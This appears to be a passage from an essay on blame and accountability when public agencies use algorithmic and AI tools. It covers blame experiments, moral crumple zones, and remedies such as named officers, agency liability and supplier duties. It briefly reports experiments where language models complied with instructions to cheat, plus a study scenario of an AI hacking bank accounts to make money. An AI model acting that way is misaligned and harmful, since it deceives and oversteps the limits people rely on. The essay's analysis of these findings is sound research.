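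Public officials may not get even this small reduction in blame. In a set of American survey experiments, participants read about a judge who put a repeat drunk driver on probation, and the driver then killed a pedestrian. On a scale of 0 to 100, the first 2,765 participants blamed the judge about 9 points more if he had followed an algorithm's advice than if he had decided alone, and about 6 points more if he had rejected its advice to jail the driver. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects. In a further sample of 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

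The algorithm did not protect the judge from blame, and he was blamed no more for rejecting its advice than for following it. Some participants thought he should have relied more on his own judgment, and this view explained about two-thirds of the small extra blame for following the algorithm. The two sets of results may differ because a judge has a duty to think for himself, whereas someone dividing points with a charity does not.

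The judge's mistake was also to be too lenient, and it had an obvious victim. None of the experiments included a judge who wrongly jailed someone harmless, a mistake that would be closer to wrongly refusing a licence or an asylum claim.

Officials may expect algorithmic advice to protect them from blame more than it would. In Kentucky, a lenient recommendation from a risk-scoring program made judges about 50% more likely to grant lenient bail in borderline cases. The researcher who found this suggested that judges expected less blame if the program had recommended leniency. That expectation may lead judges to follow the program even if the public would blame them just as much.

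Findings about whole agencies conflict more directly. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,483 participants in the Netherlands held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. But *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) found that 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for an error if AI had made or assisted the decision.

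Experiments with 3,600 people on contracting out public services count against a cultural explanation, because politicians generally found it harder to shift blame in East Asia. The Dutch participants may have remembered the childcare benefits scandal. They were also judging discrimination, which may anger people more than an ordinary administrative error. A study that used the same scenario in both countries could separate these explanations.

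Dutch participants also held a public body more responsible for an algorithm it had built itself than for one developed outside. This gives an agency that wants to avoid blame a reason to buy software rather than build it, although officials usually understand a bought system less well and can explain less about it.

Better explanations may not direct blame to the right people. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants, in which people blamed an AI system, its developers and its users just as much whether or not the system was explainable. An explanation can still help a court or an auditor find out who caused an error, but the public may already have decided whom to blame.

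### Giving vague orders

Delegating to a machine can also make people behave worse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the numbers they reported from ten rolls of a die, so anyone could earn more by lying. The share who were honest depended on how they made their reports:

| How participants reported the rolls | Honest |
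|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By giving software an exact rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the software | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants who turned the dial towards profit never had to write "report a six whatever I roll". Similarly, a manager might hesitate to tell staff to ignore evidence that helps an applicant, but be comfortable telling a summarising tool to "focus on risks". The participants were playing for a few cents and were not officials, so the percentages would not carry over to a licensing authority.

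In later experiments, participants wrote instructions for a human or a language model. People told to cheat as much as possible did so only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they were paid to comply. The models complied about 60% of the time in a tax task and 95% in the die task. These rates are weak evidence about current systems, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and cheated much less when a blunt prohibition was added to the instruction. The effect of the dial does not depend on these models, because the software behind it was a simple program.

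Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A manager can hint to a clerk in conversation but has to give software an instruction, which a log can preserve.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The the term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person similarly protects the system's reputation, because the nearest human operator appears to be at fault.

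Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, which was full, and shut off the pumps that could have cooled the reactor. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the accident was mainly due to human error. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

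In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots responded badly, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft. Elish notes that, under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as having worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to save the aircraft, the official explanation can only be pilot error.

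The Home Office's rule that officials must read all the evidence could work in the same way. If an official misses something that a summary left out, she has broken the rule, and the department can say the tool was only an aid. The rule protects claimants if officials have time to follow it, but otherwise it mainly shields the tool from blame.

Rules for AI agents could have this effect too. In May 2026, an MP in Singapore asked how the government would ensure "meaningful human accountability" for agents that deal with the public. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that under its voluntary guidance, organisations should set checkpoints where a human must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. A person at such a checkpoint can prevent harm if she can examine what the agent did, but if she sees only a request to approve its last step, she will probably approve it and be blamed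 for it.

Elish does not think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for the system's failure. She expects this to happen mainly in the first days after a widely reported accident. In the 1980s, software errors in a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Newspapers blamed the computer, not the technician, who could not see that anything was wrong. The story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault.

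Most wrong refusals come to light slowly and never reach the newspapers, so the public may never have a chance to blame a caseworker. In the Robodebt and Dutch childcare affairs, senior officials and ministers eventually took much of the blame. But a manager can discipline a caseworker long before an inquiry begins. Unlike the Therac-25 technician, the care-home official could have found the problem by opening the file, which makes her easy to blame. Elish's examples are a handful of accidents, so they show how a moral crumple zone forms but not how often one does.

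People sometimes blame the machine instead. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts after a user told it to make money. On average, they rated the system's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. This user had asked for something harmless and was not supervising the system, whereas Elish's operators were at the controls. Blame may therefore depend partly on whether anyone appeared to be in charge when the harm happened. An agency benefits either way, because it can discipline a caseworker or switch off a model without examining its own choices.

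### A named officer for each system

One remedy is to decide in advance who will answer for a system. Australia does this under the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) from its Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), whose current version took effect on 15 December 2025. An earlier version told agencies to name senior officials to carry out the policy but, according to the DTA's *Standard for accountable officials*, did not make those officials responsible for their agency's uses of AI. The DTA's *Standard for AI accountability* (2025) now requires someone to be accountable for each use the policy covers, and agencies must list these uses in an internal register.

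In the care-home case, the official could not say why the authority had bought the tool, how it had tested it or what it knew about omissions. Naming an officer as the "accountable use case owner" would address this problem, because the owner should be able to answer all three questions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* says owners should have, or be able to get, the expertise to identify risks.

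It also lets agencies split the role between business and technology staff. This is sensible, because the head of licensing may know nothing about language models and an engineer may know nothing about care homes. But if a summary omits a letter, the engineer can say nobody told him such letters mattered, and the head of licensing can say nobody told her the tool might drop them. The agency would still have the problem of many hands, despite having named two people. It could avoid this by writing down which questions each must answer.

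Britain has a much older and stronger version of the named officer. Each department has an *accounting officer*, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. If the accounting officer considers a minister's spending plan improper, unworkable or poor value, the officer must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The officer then carries out the order, the minister takes responsibility for it, and the head of the National Audit Office receives a copy.

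In 2015, the Cabinet Office's accounting officer objected to a £3 million grant for Kids Company, a children's charity. Two ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity collapsed within weeks. MPs knew who had insisted on the payment and who had advised against it.

The Australian rules appear to have no equivalent of the ministerial direction. Suppose a licensing authority names a deputy director as the owner of its summarising tool, and she learns that 15% of the summaries leave out something important. If she can suspend the tool, she has a real choice and should answer for it. But if she can only write to a board that has already promised the minister savings, the board may keep the tool running. Officials would then have received the same summaries if she had written a better letter or none at all.

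She has a good excuse by Thompson's test, because she warned the board and could not do more. But the authority chose her as its scapegoat before anything went wrong. When a newspaper reports the wrong refusals in June, her name is on the register, and the board can say it had put an experienced person in charge.

The board may even take more risks because she is there. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an earlier experiment by Coffman in which a player could enrich himself at a recipient's expense, directly or through an intermediary. Observers punished him less when he used the intermediary, even if he had left the intermediary unable to give the recipient anything. If the same is true of agencies, naming a powerless owner makes it safer for her superiors to keep a bad system.

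An owner therefore needs the power to refuse or suspend a system. If her superiors overrule her, they should have to sign an order that goes to an auditor, so that they answer for what happens next. She also needs the test results and the time to read them. Even then, she may never use her power if her bonus depends on the system's savings.

### Making the agency answer for whatever it uses

A refused applicant shouldn't have to work out which employee or company was at fault. Under a rule of agency responsibility, the agency answers for any output it uses, whoever caused the error. Judge McMahon took this view of ChatGPT's classifications in the humanities grants case. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026) argues for enforceable accountability that covers both agencies' own systems and those they buy. Sill wrote it for the Reason Foundation, an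 American think tank that favours small government.

This rule would solve the problem of redress, because the care-home applicant could get a new decision and compensation by showing that the refusal was wrong, even if everyone involved had an excuse. It would also remove an agency's incentive to buy software to avoid blame. To comply, the agency needs a budget for compensation, the power to correct its decisions, and enough information to recognize its mistakes.

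Whether the rule also makes agencies more careful depends on how many victims come forward. Suppose one file in 500 ends in a wrong refusal that costs the applicant £20,000, which averages £40 a file. If the authority had to compensate every victim, a check that costs £10 a file and prevents half the errors would save it £20 a file, so the check would be worth buying. If only one victim in ten discovers the error, the authority pays an average of £4 a file. The check would then save it only £2 a file, so the authority would spend less by letting the errors continue.

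Paying compensation from public money also weakens the incentive. A manager whose authority pays £20,000 loses nothing herself, because taxpayers cover the cost. The authority might pay the applicant promptly, apologise for "an administrative error" and keep using the tool as before, without explaining the decision to her.

Australian guidance does not fully settle who has to explain a decision. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Human-centred values* advises agencies to ensure that "the agency itself, or the relevant decision-maker" remains responsible for a government decision that involves AI. An agency could use the "or" to shift blame to a caseworker. The agency should always remain responsible for the applicant's loss, and decide separately whether the caseworker did anything wrong.

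### Duties on suppliers

Even an honest and well-informed authority may be unable to explain why a summary omitted a letter, because only the supplier can examine or change the model. Four duties, in a contract or a statute, would help:

- *Audit rights* let the authority, or someone it appoints, test the system and see how the supplier tested it.
- *Notice of model changes* gives the authority time to repeat its own tests before a new version reaches officials.
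- *Disclosure* requires the supplier to report known faults, such as a tendency to neglect the last pages of long files.
- *Indemnity* makes the supplier repay some or all of the compensation when its product causes a loss.

Notice of model changes may be the least burdensome of these and is easily overlooked. Suppose the licensing authority tests its tool on 300 files in January and finds important omissions in nine summaries. In March the supplier switches to a newer model that writes more smoothly but makes such omissions in 27 summaries of the same files. Without notice, the authority would keep quoting the January figure. Thirty days' notice would give it time to rerun the files and refuse the new version, if the contract let it keep the old one.

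Indemnity is harder to get. A supplier that charges £1 a file will not willingly accept liability for harm that averages £40 a file, and it can reasonably say that officials were supposed to check the summaries. A full indemnity could also make the authority careless, since someone else would pay for its mistakes. Splitting the cost would give both sides a reason to prevent errors.

Contracts protect only agencies that can bargain. A large ministry may get audit rights from a leading AI company, but a small council probably has to accept the standard terms. Model clauses, such as a set the software company Appinventiv says Australia published in March 2025, can help the council know what to ask for. A statute would do more, because it would give the council the same rights as the ministry.

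Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that British technology officials call their department's partnerships with AI companies "collaborations" and not "procurement", because they plan to develop the tools further instead of using them off the shelf. A collaboration can have strict terms too, but officials who don't think of themselves as buyers may not ask for them.

A supplier may also depend on another company, as when a small firm sells the council a summarising tool built on a much larger company's model. The firm cannot promise access to a model it doesn't control, so the duties have to bind both companies. The companies owe all of these duties to the authority, so the applicant gets an answer only if the authority asks the supplier and then tells her.

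### A second opinion with a right to dissent

A second adviser could catch an omission before the official signs. This could be a colleague who reads the original file or a differently built system that produces its own summary. The official would see the advice from both advisers, and the second could record an objection that the official could not delete.

A second tool helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each tool omits something important from 100 of 1,000 files. If their errors are unrelated, the second tool will miss about 10 of the first tool's omissions and catch 90. But models from different companies often behave alike. If the second tool misses 60 of those omissions, it catches only 40, and the official may trust the 60 incomplete summaries more because both tools agree. An authority should measure this overlap on real files before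 it pays for a second tool.

A search program that lists every letter from an inspector might catch more than another language model would, because it works so differently. A person who reads the whole file would probably catch the most but could take two hours, so the authority would have to reserve full readings for a random sample and the most serious cases.

The record of dissent matters because an official can ignore a good second opinion. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, people who acted selfishly against good advice received the most punishment. An official who knows an objection will stay on file may therefore take it more seriously. The American surveys about the judge support this less, since rejecting advice did not reliably increase blame.

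Objections also have to reach someone who can act on them. Sandra Palmen's memo about the Dutch childcare benefits took more than three years to reach parliament, and Michael McDonald's email about the humanities grants did not stop the cancellations. If objections went automatically to an auditor, as a British ministerial direction does, an agency could not hide them so easily.

Staff may still keep quiet if their manager writes their appraisals, so the second adviser should work for a different manager, and the authority should protect her from retaliation. It should not judge her performance by the number of objections she raises, because a target would lead her to raise trivial ones.

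### One wrong refusal under each arrangement

The care-home applicant's problem began with one faulty summary. Each arrangement would help her in a different way:

| Who answers | What this repairs for the applicant | What the person or body needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named officer | She learns why the authority used the tool and what it knew about omissions | Test results and the power to suspend the tool | Managers overrule the officer and then blame her |
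| The agency | She gets a new decision and compensation without proving who was careless | Money, the whole file and the power to change the decision | It pays her and changes nothing |
| The supplier | The authority can investigate why the summary omitted the letter | The file, the instructions and the same version of the model | The contract gives no right to an answer, or the old model is gone |
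| A second adviser | Someone may find the letter before the official refuses the licence | The whole file and a protected right to record an objection | The adviser misses the same letter, or the official ignores the objection |

Only the second adviser could have prevented the refusal. After the refusal, holding the agency responsible helps the applicant most, because nobody has to find out why the summary was wrong. But that may not help the next applicant. A named officer with the power to suspend the tool could protect the next applicant, particularly if the contract lets the officer demand an explanation from the supplier.

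The officer would also help the MP who asked the minister about the refusal. But British civil servants usually speak to committees on the minister's behalf, so the officer might have to repeat the minister's answer that the official had considered all the evidence. An accounting officer answers to Parliament in her own right. If the owner of an important system had the same standing, MPs could ask her directly how often summaries omitted letters and whether anyone had refused her request to suspend the tool.

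The official who signed is still answerable for what she could reasonably have checked. If she had two hours for the file and spent them on something else, she deserves some of the blame. If she had ten minutes, the person who set that limit should have to explain it. She should also be able to refuse to decide from the summary alone and ask for more time. If her manager says no, the file should record his refusal and his name.
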